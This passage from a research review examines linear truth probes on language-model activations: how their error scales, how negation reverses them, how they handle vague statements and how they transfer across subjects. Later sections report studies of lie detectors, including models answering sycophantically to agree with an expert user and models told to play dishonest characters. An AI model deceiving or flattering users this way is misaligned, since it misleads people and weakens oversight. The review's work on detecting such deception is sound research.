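The definition therefore needs a limit on who counts as a reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes measuring information relative to a chosen class of readers. Its example is an encrypted message, which in the standard mathematical sense contains plenty of information about an opponent's plans but is useless to anyone who can't break the code. For truth probes, a sensible class might be linear probes and small neural networks that learn from labelled activations and have no other source of facts about the test statements. An irreducible internal margin is then a fall-off that remains for every reader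 in the class.

Researchers disagree about how complex the probes should be allowed to be. Many prefer simple ones, because a complex probe might learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that there is no real difference between the two and recommend always choosing the most accurate probe. Their tasks were grammatical, such as labelling nouns and verbs, and a probe can learn a lot about those from its training examples. It is less able to learn separate facts this way, since labels for claims about the Rhine and the Danube don't tell it how long the Loire is. Complex probes therefore seem fairly safe to use as long as the test statements are about things absent from the training data.

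Every probe's error is an upper bound on the lowest achievable error, apart from chance variation in the test sample. If a linear probe is wrong on 30% of near-boundary statements, the lowest achievable error there is at most 30% and could be zero. Pimentel and colleagues derive the equivalent result for information, showing that any probe gives a lower bound on how much information the activations contain and that the best probe gives the tightest bound. According to *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023), training a linear probe amounts to finding the highest such bound that a linear probe can give.

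The bound can be very loose. Suppose two true statements have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two false ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe can classify more than three of them correctly, but the product of the two numbers is 1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones.

A verbal report can be more accurate than a probe for a similar reason. To answer a question about a statement, a model uses all its layers and can draw on what it computed at every earlier token, while the usual probe gets one vector from one layer. When the report is more accurate, the activations must contain information that the probe missed, perhaps at another position. If the model's own later layers count as a permitted reader, the report's error becomes the tighter upper bound. Probes can also be more accurate than reports. On the number comparisons, the seven small models answered 50–70%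 of questions correctly, while the classifier probes were right at least 93% of the time.

### Six tests

No single experiment can show that a fall-off is irreducible. Researchers can only try to remove it in different ways and see what remains.

| Test | Error it can remove |
|---|---|
| Retrain on near-boundary statements | A direction or threshold that suits only clear cases |
| Add training labels | Estimation error in the probe |
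| Use a richer probe | Errors from forcing a curved boundary to be flat |
| Read more layers and tokens | Errors from looking in the wrong place |
| Average over rewordings | Noise from wording |
| Compare model sizes | Gaps in a smaller model's knowledge |

Retraining removed much of the error that Poulis and colleagues saw on their five-city lists. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, describes a retraining test for single mistakes, in which one adds the misclassified item to the training data with its correct label and checks whether the retrained classifier gets it right. This test is too easy for most truth probes, because with 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on up to 4,097 statements. The retrained probe has to be tested on new statements near the boundary.

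Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how the number of labels, probe type, layers, tokens and model size affect probe error. They turned facts from a public database into pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" (true) and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" (false). They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels, then tested them on 36,000 statements about types of relation that the training data didn't cover. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5.

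Error depended heavily on the number of labels. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a linear probe that read all layers and tokens needed about 6,200 labels to reach an error of 0.20 and about 16,000 to reach 0.15. It didn't reach 0.10 even with a million. On the 72-billion-parameter model, it reached 0.10 with about 2,900. A fall-off measured with a thousand labels on a mid-sized model could therefore be largely estimation error.

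Replacing the linear probe on a single vector with a small neural network made almost no difference, changing AUROC by an average of −0.001 across 13 models, even with a million labels. Changing which layers and tokens the probe read helped much more, especially on smaller models. The best layer was always 64–80% of the way through the model, and using it instead of the last layer reduced error by 0.085 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 0.018 on the largest. Reading all layers and tokens, instead of one token at one layer, raised AUROC by 0.08 on the smallest model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest.

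A probe that reads more also needs more labels. With only 32 labels, the probe that read everything had an AUROC 0.28 lower than the single-token probe on the largest model. If a probe that reads more fails on a small set of borderline statements, there may be too few statements to train it on.

With a million labels, error levelled off at 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and at 0.056 for the largest. Each doubling of model size multiplied this error by about 0.86. Wu and Wei also fitted formulas that allowed for some error to remain at unlimited size, and their estimates of that remaining error never exceeded 0.002. This is evidence against a fixed limit for all models, though it relies on extending the trend a long way. Reaching an error of 0.01 would take about 250 trillion parameters on the fitted line for Qwen2.5, and about 600 billion on the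 steeper line for the newer Qwen3.5 family.

Comparing model sizes can't show whether the error in any one model is removable, because a larger model has different activations and the smaller one might lack the information. The error levels that Wu and Wei measured aren't firm estimates of the lowest achievable error either, since a probe trained on the same types of relation as the test statements might do better.

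A probe with an error of 0.056 could also still do badly on some groups of statements. One that guessed on a third of the statements and ranked the rest perfectly would have the same AUROC. The database facts have no measure of distance from a boundary, so these averages can't show whether the remaining errors are concentrated near one.

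## Negated statements: when the probe reads the sentence form

Negation causes large errors even on statements that are clearly true or false. Many probes correctly classify "The city of Paris is in France" as true but misclassify "The city of Paris is not in France", which is just as clearly false and takes the same knowledge to judge.

### Worse than guessing

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's non-linear probes for the open model LLaMA 30b. They negated some of the statements about science and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They first trained probes only on plain statements about other topics, then ran a second round that added the plain versions of the test statements and negated statements from whichever of the two topics wasn't being tested. The table gives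 the range of accuracy over the three late layers they tried.

| Test statements | Training without negations | Training with some negations |
|---|---|---|
| Science, plain | 81–83% | |
| Science, negated | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies, plain | 72–77% | |
| Companies, negated | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. In a shorter version of the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, they list candidates such as "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". The first can't be the whole explanation, because a probe that had learned it would label every negated statement false and be right about half the time. For accuracy to fall to 37%, the probe must label false negated statements "true" more often than it does true ones.

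They also tried the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues, which searches for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities summing to one. Its accuracy was 50–57%. A probe could satisfy the method's penalties perfectly without detecting truth, by giving 1 to every plain statement and 0 to every negated one, and it would be right half the time.

### One direction that tracks truth and one that flips

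Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature they call "close association" would produce a reversal. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe that measured association would correctly label "Paris is in France" true, but would wrongly label "Paris is not in France" true and "Paris is not in Australia" false.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, give a formula that makes this idea measurable. They approximate the activation of a statement as

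a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that kind on that topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The vector t_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. For city statements, τ·p is +1 exactly when the sentence names the city's real country, so t_P behaves just like a measure of association.

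Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A mean-difference probe trained on the two plain statements below has the direction (2, 4), which mixes t_G and t_P. A probe trained on all four has the direction (2, 0), because the t_P parts cancel in the averages.

| Statement | Activation | Score, trained on plain | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
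| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe gets both plain statements right and both negated ones wrong. In general, a mean-difference probe trained on plain statements gives a true negated statement the score

2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

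and a false one the same score with the opposite sign. The outcome depends only on which vector is longer. If t_P is longer, the probe reverses negated statements. If t_G is longer, it classifies them correctly, and if the two are equally long, every negated statement scores zero.

Bürger and colleagues tested the formula on layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using plain and negated statements on six topics. They estimated both directions from five topics and tested them on the sixth. The general direction classified both kinds of statement accurately. The polarity-sensitive direction did well on plain statements but got almost all negated ones wrong. They found the same two-direction structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B. Number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" were an exception, because true and false ones separated only along the general direction.

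Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements fixed most of the problem. On new topics, logistic regression trained this way was about as accurate (94.5%) as the method Bürger and colleagues designed around their two directions (93.9%). Their method was more accurate on statements joined by "and" or "or", at 75% compared with 70% for logistic regression.

Adding negations probably helped Levinstein and Herrmann so much less partly because they added so few. For the science test, they added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 plain ones, so negations made up only about 3% of the training data. They also used a different model, read much later layers and took the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

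The balanced recipe also works on a larger and newer model. *Social Priors* (2026) fits a general direction to Qwen3-32B with Bürger and colleagues' formula, using only city statements, Spanish translations and the negations of both. The direction's AUROC was 1.0 among plain statements and also among negated ones. On 200 held-out statements, it scored between 0.94 and 1.00 across 15 versions of the model.

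### The reversal fades in later layers

Bürger and colleagues looked at one layer per model, while Poulis and colleagues looked at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain city statements and tested it on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were already almost perfect on plain statements, but their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0. In the middle layers, the probes did well on both.

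To find out why, Poulis and colleagues subtracted each topic's average and then averaged the true and the false statements separately. They measured how much of the remaining variation, the truth-related variance, lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions.

| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | declining | larger than t_P's |

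Variance grows with the square of length, so the shares at layer 7 imply that t_P is roughly twice as long as t_G, as in the worked example. The formula then predicts the reversal at layer 7, overlapping scores around layer 12 and recovery in later layers. Bürger and colleagues saw the overlap at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, a close relative of this model, where the direction learned from plain statements didn't separate true negated statements from false ones. The shares don't add up to 1, probably because some features correlate with truth only within a single topic. Bürger and colleagues found that they could still separate true city statements from false ones after removing both directions.

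Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and isn't a universal property of truth directions. Their measurements support this for the model they studied, though the formula can still describe every layer if the lengths of the two vectors vary by layer. They also say that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, which is a little misleading, because a direction that registered only the presence of "not" couldn't separate true plain statements from false ones. The early probes seem to detect whether the city and country belong together, without accounting for how "not" changes the claim.

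Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false city statements separated along one direction when plain and along the opposite direction when negated. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they lined up. A similar reversal can occur without the word "not". True and false statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated along opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B but along a common one in LLaMA-2-70B.

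### More capable models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether the reversal depends on the model. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics, then tested them on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 on negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
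| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues argue that the inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann blamed on the probing method is in the model. The trend supports them, and the choice of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upward. But an AUROC above 0.5 is a weak criterion for success, and they probed each model at only one layer, the one where true and false statements separated best. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. At such a layer we would expect some topics to score above 0.5 and others below, and at a later layer all six might have scored above it. A failure on this test shows only that t_P was at least as strong as the general truth direction at that layer, not that the model lacks a general direction.

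In a small model, a direction fitted to plain statements can almost completely reverse true and false on negated ones, even when a general direction works. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied fourteen models of up to about 3 billion parameters but tested negation in only one, Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14 of 28, a direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the same negated statements. The best direction for plain statements and the best direction for negated statements were about 115 degrees apart (cosine −0.415).

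Vicidomini chose that layer for its performance on plain statements, so choosing a layer this way doesn't protect against reversal. Vicidomini also looked for the main direction in which true and false versions of a statement differed, using a mixture of plain and negated pairs without marking which was which. This direction, the strongest signal that looks like truth in the middle of this model, reverses under negation. It was almost parallel to the polarity-sensitive direction, with a cosine of 0.959, and had a cosine of only 0.157 with the general one.

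The effects of layer and model capability may have the same cause. Marks and Tegmark propose that larger models form more abstract features than smaller ones, and that features may also become more abstract in the later layers of a single model. If so, a weak model might combine "not" with the rest of the sentence only in its later layers, or only partly. No one has yet tested this by tracking both directions through every layer of models of many sizes.

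### Reversal is not a margin

Noise near a boundary can't explain an AUROC close to 0, because noise alone never pushes accuracy below 50%. Poulis and colleagues' test set had 478 negated statements, half of them true. If the scores had been random, the standard error of the AUROC would have been about 0.026, so a value near 0 is about 19 standard errors below chance. The scores must therefore contain nearly all the information needed to separate true statements from false ones, but they rank the false ones higher.

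A margin that excludes borderline cases would not catch these errors, because simple facts about cities are not borderline. The probe's scores can also be far from its threshold. In the worked example, the probe trained on plain statements gives the negated ones scores of 6 and −6, so a user who threw out every score between −5 and 5 would keep both mistakes.

Researchers have removed the reversal by balancing the training data and by reading a later layer, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports that retrained probes handle negation. These fixes leave the language model unchanged, so the reversal doesn't come from a limit on what its activations contain. But balancing the data for negation removes only one misleading feature. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters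 with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, and the researchers call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts.

An AUROC near 0.5 is easier to mistake for a real limit. If t_G and t_P are equally long, a probe trained on plain statements gives every negated statement a score of zero, apart from noise. The scores cluster at the threshold, so the probe does no better than guessing. An irreducible internal margin would produce the same pattern. But Bürger and colleagues found that the general direction classifies the same statements accurately at layer 12. A chance-level result in a transfer test can therefore come from two strong signals cancelling out.

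## Borderline and ambiguous statements

A probe that labels "The city of Paris is not in France" true is wrong, but it is less clear what a probe should output for a borderline statement such as "A man of 178 centimetres is tall".

### Vagueness, ambiguity and ignorance

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes vague words from ambiguous ones. A vague word such as "tall" has one meaning with a fuzzy boundary, while an ambiguous word such as "harmful" has several distinct meanings, including physical, emotional and reputational harm. Some words are both. Even when "harmful" refers only to emotional harm, it can be unclear whether a remark counts as harmful.

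Borderline and ambiguous statements differ from statements whose truth someone simply doesn't know. A person who doesn't know whether the Loire is longer than 1,000 kilometres can look it up. But Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, note that someone can know Gloria's exact height and still be unsure whether she is tall. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) labels a statement "neither" when a model's knowledge doesn't sufficiently support the statement or its negation. That definition fits ignorance better than vagueness.

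Adding a detail usually resolves ambiguity. "George Bush was president in 1989" is true of the United States and false of France. Suppose a probe scores the sentence 4 when it names the United States and −4 when it names France. If the activation for the original sentence were the average of those two activations, its score would be zero, because a linear probe scores an average of activations as the average of their scores. If the model represented only the American reading, the score would be near 4. A score of zero could therefore come from a sentence with two readings, neither of them borderline, and researchers could check for this by adding the country.

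### What counts as a correct reading

Extra detail doesn't help with "tall", so the correct reading depends on what vagueness is. Williamson holds that vague words have precise boundaries that we don't know, a view that *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) summarises alongside its rivals. The boundary for "tall" might be at 177.3 centimetres. Williamson explains our ignorance with a margin for error. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have been somewhere else, and nobody's judgements would have followed it exactly.

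Other philosophers think that borderline statements have no truth value. *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (2026) develops a version of this view that can treat the gap between true and false as a third value, "undetermined". A third group of theories uses degrees of truth. In *Predicate and Set Bundles in Multi-valued Logic* (2026), for example, "n grains make a heap" becomes less true as n shrinks.

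| Theory | Correct reading at 178 cm | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp but unknowable line | True or false, but nobody knows which | A label on the wrong side of the line |
| No truth value | Neither | Either label |
| Degrees of truth | A number, perhaps 0.6 | A probability far from that number |

A gradual fall in accuracy is well defined only if a sharp line separates true statements from false ones, because the formula Φ(|d|/σ) needs a distance d from a boundary. The other two theories have no such boundary. If borderline statements have no truth value, a probe with two labels is wrong about all of them, even if it reads the model's representations accurately. If truth comes in degrees, a probability of 0.6 at 178 centimetres may be exactly right, but the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues would penalise it for being near 0.5.

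Even if "tall" had a sharp cutoff, researchers could not directly measure how a probe's accuracy falls near it, because nobody knows where it is. They could use human votes as labels instead, but disagreement among speakers would also lower the measured accuracy. If 60% of speakers call a man of 178 centimetres tall, no fixed label can agree with more than 60% of them. A probe's agreement with individual speakers would therefore drop for borderline heights even if the model represented the word perfectly.

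### A possible signal of ambiguity

A second probe might flag statements that have no single correct label. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried this for ambiguous questions in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, using Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They paired questions from two collections, AmbigQA and SituatedQA, with clearer versions. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" became "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" They averaged the layer 14 activations over all the tokens in each question and trained a linear probe on 400 questions of each kind. On 1,000 new questions of each kind, the probes were 91–95% accurate for AmbigQA and 94–97% for SituatedQA.

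Very few of the numbers in each activation seemed to matter. Adding random noise to one of them in Mistral and Gemma, or to three in Llama, sharply reduced the probe's accuracy. The same numbers, which Zhang and colleagues call "ambiguity-encoding neurons", ranked highest in both collections. Probes that used only these neurons did nearly as well as the full probes and transferred from one collection to the other.

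But the clear questions are usually longer, because they are the ambiguous ones with detail added, and averaging over tokens can turn length into a strong signal. Suppose one number in the activation is 300 at the first token and zero everywhere else. Its average is 30 for a question of ten tokens and 20 for a question of fifteen. In Llama and Mistral models, a few numbers are known to be enormous at the first token, so a probe could measure length from just one to three neurons. In Gemma, the reduced probe was already over 90% accurate by layer 2, when the model has done little to combine the words into a meaning.

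Zhang and colleagues also tested their reduced probes on 1,000 mostly unambiguous trivia questions that had not been rewritten, and the probes correctly classified 89–98% of them as clear. This is some evidence that the probes were not just detecting rewriting, though trivia questions also tend to be long and specific. Comparing ambiguous and clear questions of equal length would be a better test.

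Shifting these neurons also made the models decline or ask for clarification on ambiguous questions that they had always answered directly. Llama did so about half the time, and the other two models 12–24% of the time. However, Zhang and colleagues built the shift by comparing ambiguous questions that a model had declined to answer with clear ones that it had answered. The shift may therefore have made the models more likely to decline in general, without making them treat the question as ambiguous.

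### Near-ties between next words

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, reports apparent evidence for an irreducible internal margin. Mabrok ran Wikipedia passages through six models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and, at each token, measured the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens. A gap of 0.05 means that the most likely token is only about 5% more probable than the second. The 5th percentile of these gaps was between 0.041 and 0.055 in all six models, and Mabrok calls this an "irreducible ambiguity floor".

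The gap at the 5th percentile stayed nearly constant across the models, but the share of close calls fell. Positions with a gap below 0.5 made up 47–51% of the total in the three smaller models and 40–45% in the three larger ones.

Even the floor may have moved. The table compares the smaller and larger model in each family.

| Family | 5th percentile, smaller → larger | Median, smaller → larger |
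|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.041 → 0.047 | 0.487 → 0.586 |
| OPT | 0.050 → 0.055 | 0.536 → 0.641 |
| Pythia | 0.048 → 0.047 | 0.507 → 0.555 |

In the GPT-2 and OPT families, the 5th percentile rose by 10–15% and the median by about 20%. With roughly 1,800 positions per model, chance alone would shift the 5th percentile by about 0.005. The data therefore don't show whether the floor is fixed or rises slowly with model size. The largest of these models is also very small by current standards.

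The more serious problem is that a near-tie between next words doesn't necessarily reflect uncertainty about what is true. After "The Loire flows through the city of", a model might find "Tours" and "Nantes" almost equally likely, and both make the sentence true. After "The capital of Australia is", a weak model might assign a much higher probability to "Sydney" than to any other word, which makes the sentence false. Mabrok attributes the floor to places where several continuations are acceptable. This is a property of language and could hold even for a model with complete knowledge. Truth probes usually read at the full stop, where the competing tokens are ways to begin the next sentence.

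The two kinds of boundary coincide only if the next word is itself a judgment of truth, as when a prompt asks whether a statement is true or false. If "true" and "false" are the two most likely answers, the gap between them is zero exactly when the model gives them equal probability. Repeating Mabrok's measurement with such prompts would show whether the gaps near the boundary stay small as models grow. This would test only the model's stated answers, though, and a probe might still separate the statements.

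### What researchers have measured along a graded series

No published study seems to have tested a truth probe on a series of statements that apply a vague word, such as "hot", to gradually changing cases. Most of the closest work examines models' outputs. Misra and Rayz (2021), in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, gave RoBERTa, a small language model, sentences such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and measured how strongly it inferred that the room was cool, warm or hot. The scores changed gradually with temperature but were noisy, and at 50 °C the model scored "cold" higher than "hot".

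Later studies have compared models with people. *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (2023) did this for words like "strong", and *VAQUUM* (2025) did it for phrases like "a few" that describe quantities in pictures. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) measured how one Claude Haiku model turns ten vague words into numbers, but doesn't yet have human answers for comparison.

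In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) gave six models with up to 9 billion parameters sentences containing temperatures from −20 to 100 °C and measured how far apart their activations were for different temperatures. If the models divided temperatures sharply into hot and cold, activations on opposite sides of about 22 °C should be unusually far apart, but a formula without an extra jump there fitted the distances better in nearly every layer examined. Using the same method, Cacioli found a jump between 9 and 10, and a larger one between 99 and 100, where numbers gain a digit.

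This suggests that the models represent temperature smoothly, but it doesn't show how they represent the truth of "22 degrees is hot". The distance between two activations depends on all the differences between them, so a sharp jump along one truth direction could easily go unnoticed.

### A test with heights

A direct test could use "A man of x centimetres is tall for an adult man in Britain", with x running from 150 to 200. The sentence names a country because what counts as tall depends on the comparison group. Centimetres are better than feet and inches because every height in the series has three digits. With feet and inches, the number of inches goes from one digit to two between 5 feet 9 and 5 feet 10 (about 175 and 178 centimetres). A jump there like the one Cacioli found between 9 and 10 could be mistaken for a sharp boundary for "tall".

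The choice of training data matters even more. If researchers trained the probe on statements about men of 150 and 200 centimetres, it could learn to detect height rather than truth. Its scores would then rise smoothly through the middle of the range even if the model had a sharp cutoff for "tall". It would be better to train the probe on clear-cut statements about other subjects, half of them negated, and then test it on statements that use "short". A probe that detects height will give "A man of 195 centimetres is tall" and "A man of 195 centimetres is short" similar scores, while a truth probe should give them opposite ones.

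At each height, researchers would record the probe's score, the model's answer and the share of people who agree. P(True) is more useful than a one-word answer, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that language models tend to force borderline cases into crisp categories. It would also help to ask the same people twice, because Misra and Rayz describe an older experiment in which people who judged borderline cases again a few weeks later often contradicted themselves.

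The next table shows the expected curves if the midpoint is 177 centimetres. The noisy reader applies a sharp cutoff but misreads each height, with errors that have a standard deviation of 6 centimetres. This gives a median error of about 4 centimetres, which is realistic because the best number probes of Yuchi and colleagues had a median error of 2.3% on artificial text, or about 4 centimetres at this height. The spread is the standard deviation across different wordings of the same statement.

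| Height | Sharp line | Noisy reader, average | Noisy reader, spread | Graded, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 cm | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 171 cm | 0 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 177 cm | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 183 cm | 1 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 189 cm | 1 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.98 |

The noisy reader and the graded representation produce the same plot of average probability against height, but they differ on individual wordings. At 177 centimetres, the noisy reader gives half the wordings a probability near 1 and the other half a probability near 0, while a graded representation gives all of them about 0.5. If the noisy reader misread every wording of a given height in the same way, this spread would disappear, but the curve would become jagged. For example, the model might treat 176 centimetres as tall and 178 as not tall.

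The experiment also needs a control with a known boundary, such as "A man of x centimetres is taller than 177 centimetres". Yuchi and colleagues found that models made no mistakes when comparing two numbers in the same notation, so the model's answers should switch abruptly at 177. This is still worth checking, because Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B represented lengths in an orderly way but did no better than chance at comparing them.

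If the probe's curve were equally gradual for "tall" and for the control, the likely cause would be imprecise processing of the numbers. If it were gradual only for "tall" and followed the share of people who agree, the model would be representing something graded about the word. That could be a degree of truth or just a prediction of how many people would say "tall", and the curve alone couldn't show which. Researchers could measure a loss of accuracy near the boundary only in the control, because it is the only series with a known boundary.

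## Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar subjects

The height experiment would use a probe trained on other subjects, so it would work only if the truth direction for those subjects also separated true from false statements about height. Researchers have run many such transfer tests, with mixed results. A statement can also be unfamiliar to the language model itself, perhaps because it contains typos or a word order that was rare in the model's training text. A retrained test suits that problem better.

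### Training a probe on more subjects

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. With LLaMA2-7b-chat, the probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA answers but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, barely better than guessing. When they asked the model whether each answer was correct, it was right about 63% of the time on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

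Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, from three other kinds. Accuracy rose to 69% for a logistic probe and 70% for a mean-difference probe, compared with 65% for the model's own verdicts. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each, since ten per dataset worked about as well as 800. But adding training examples from the eight test datasets raised the logistic probe's accuracy to 79%, so broad training had closed only part of the gap. Misplaced thresholds may explain some of the remaining gap, because they measured accuracy at a fixed threshold of zero instead of AUROC.

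A separate test of about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat was more encouraging. The best probe recovered about 92% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on the other datasets. However, if a directly trained probe is 90% accurate on yes/no questions, guessing would recover 56% of that accuracy. The 92% is also the highest result from all the probes tested, and only 36% of those on middle or late layers recovered more than 80%.

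### Directions that look unrelated

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about correctness probes in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained one probe on each of seven question sets, using Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions transferred to one another, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer well. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When a penalty forced most of each probe's weights to zero, most pairs of probes relied on almost entirely different numbers in the activation.

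Training on six sets together did not produce a good probe for the seventh. A weighted sum of the six separate directions also performed worse than a probe trained on the seventh set, even when Azizian and colleagues chose the weights using labelled examples from that set. They conclude that models have several geometries of truth, each tied to a kind of task.

Low cosines between directions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) found directions that separate right from wrong candidate answers in small models. In two of the models, the cosines between the directions for school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were all between −0.15 and 0.15. Yet the science direction worked on related exam subjects, though not on TruthfulQA.

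*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) explains how probes with nearly perpendicular directions can give similar scores. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and across the test statements the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second only 0.1. Probes with the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, so they seem almost opposed. But their scores for a statement differ by only six times the second number, which is small compared with the variation in the first. If the two numbers are uncorrelated, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.998.

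Ying and colleagues therefore use a cosine that takes the spread of the activations into account:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. In the experiments, this correlation explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Users can't rely on it for advance warning about a new subject, though, because w₂ comes from a probe trained on labelled statements about that subject.

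This undermines the argument from low cosines, but it doesn't explain the failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues measured. The choice of layer may be one reason, since they probed only the last layer and the one three-quarters of the way through the model. Poulis and colleagues found with negation that probes from different layers can transfer very differently even when all are nearly perfect on the subject they were trained on.

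### Five types of truth and two types of lie

Ying and colleagues propose that a model has some truth directions that work for nearly every subject, some for several and some for only one. They tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five types of statement.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | 99 < 100 |
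| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", after a description of an honest act |

The probes used layer 33 of 80, a middle layer, because they transferred best there. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type of statement and also did well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. Truth in fiction is an especially useful case because a probe that only detected agreement with the real world should struggle with statements about Frodo.

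The probes did much worse on sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again after adding a short biography of an expert user who favoured a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted its response as a lie. In the matching honest cases, the user favoured the model's original answer. Probes trained on the five types had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these responses. The result was much the same when they kept only the questions the model had originally answered correctly, which made every sycophantic answer false and every honest one true.

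Another dataset is harder to interpret because its prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement went against that instruction, so Ying and colleagues labelled it a lie. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. Reversing its output would give about 0.72, so the probe had learned something about factual truth, but the labels had reversed its sign.

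A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as the best probe for each, so the activations already contained the relevant information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar recovery. In the original probe's training data, the true answer always matched the answer prescribed for the model, so the probe could have learned to track either. A new probe trained with added cases where the two differed reached an AUROC of 1.000 in one model's final layer, although it also had more labelled data.

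### One truth direction or a sum of several

A joint probe, trained on several subjects together, can succeed even if those subjects don't share a truth feature. Suppose truth about cities affects only the first number in an activation, and truth about chemistry affects only the second. A probe trained on cities has the direction (1, 0), a probe trained on chemistry has (0, 1), and a joint probe has (1, 1).

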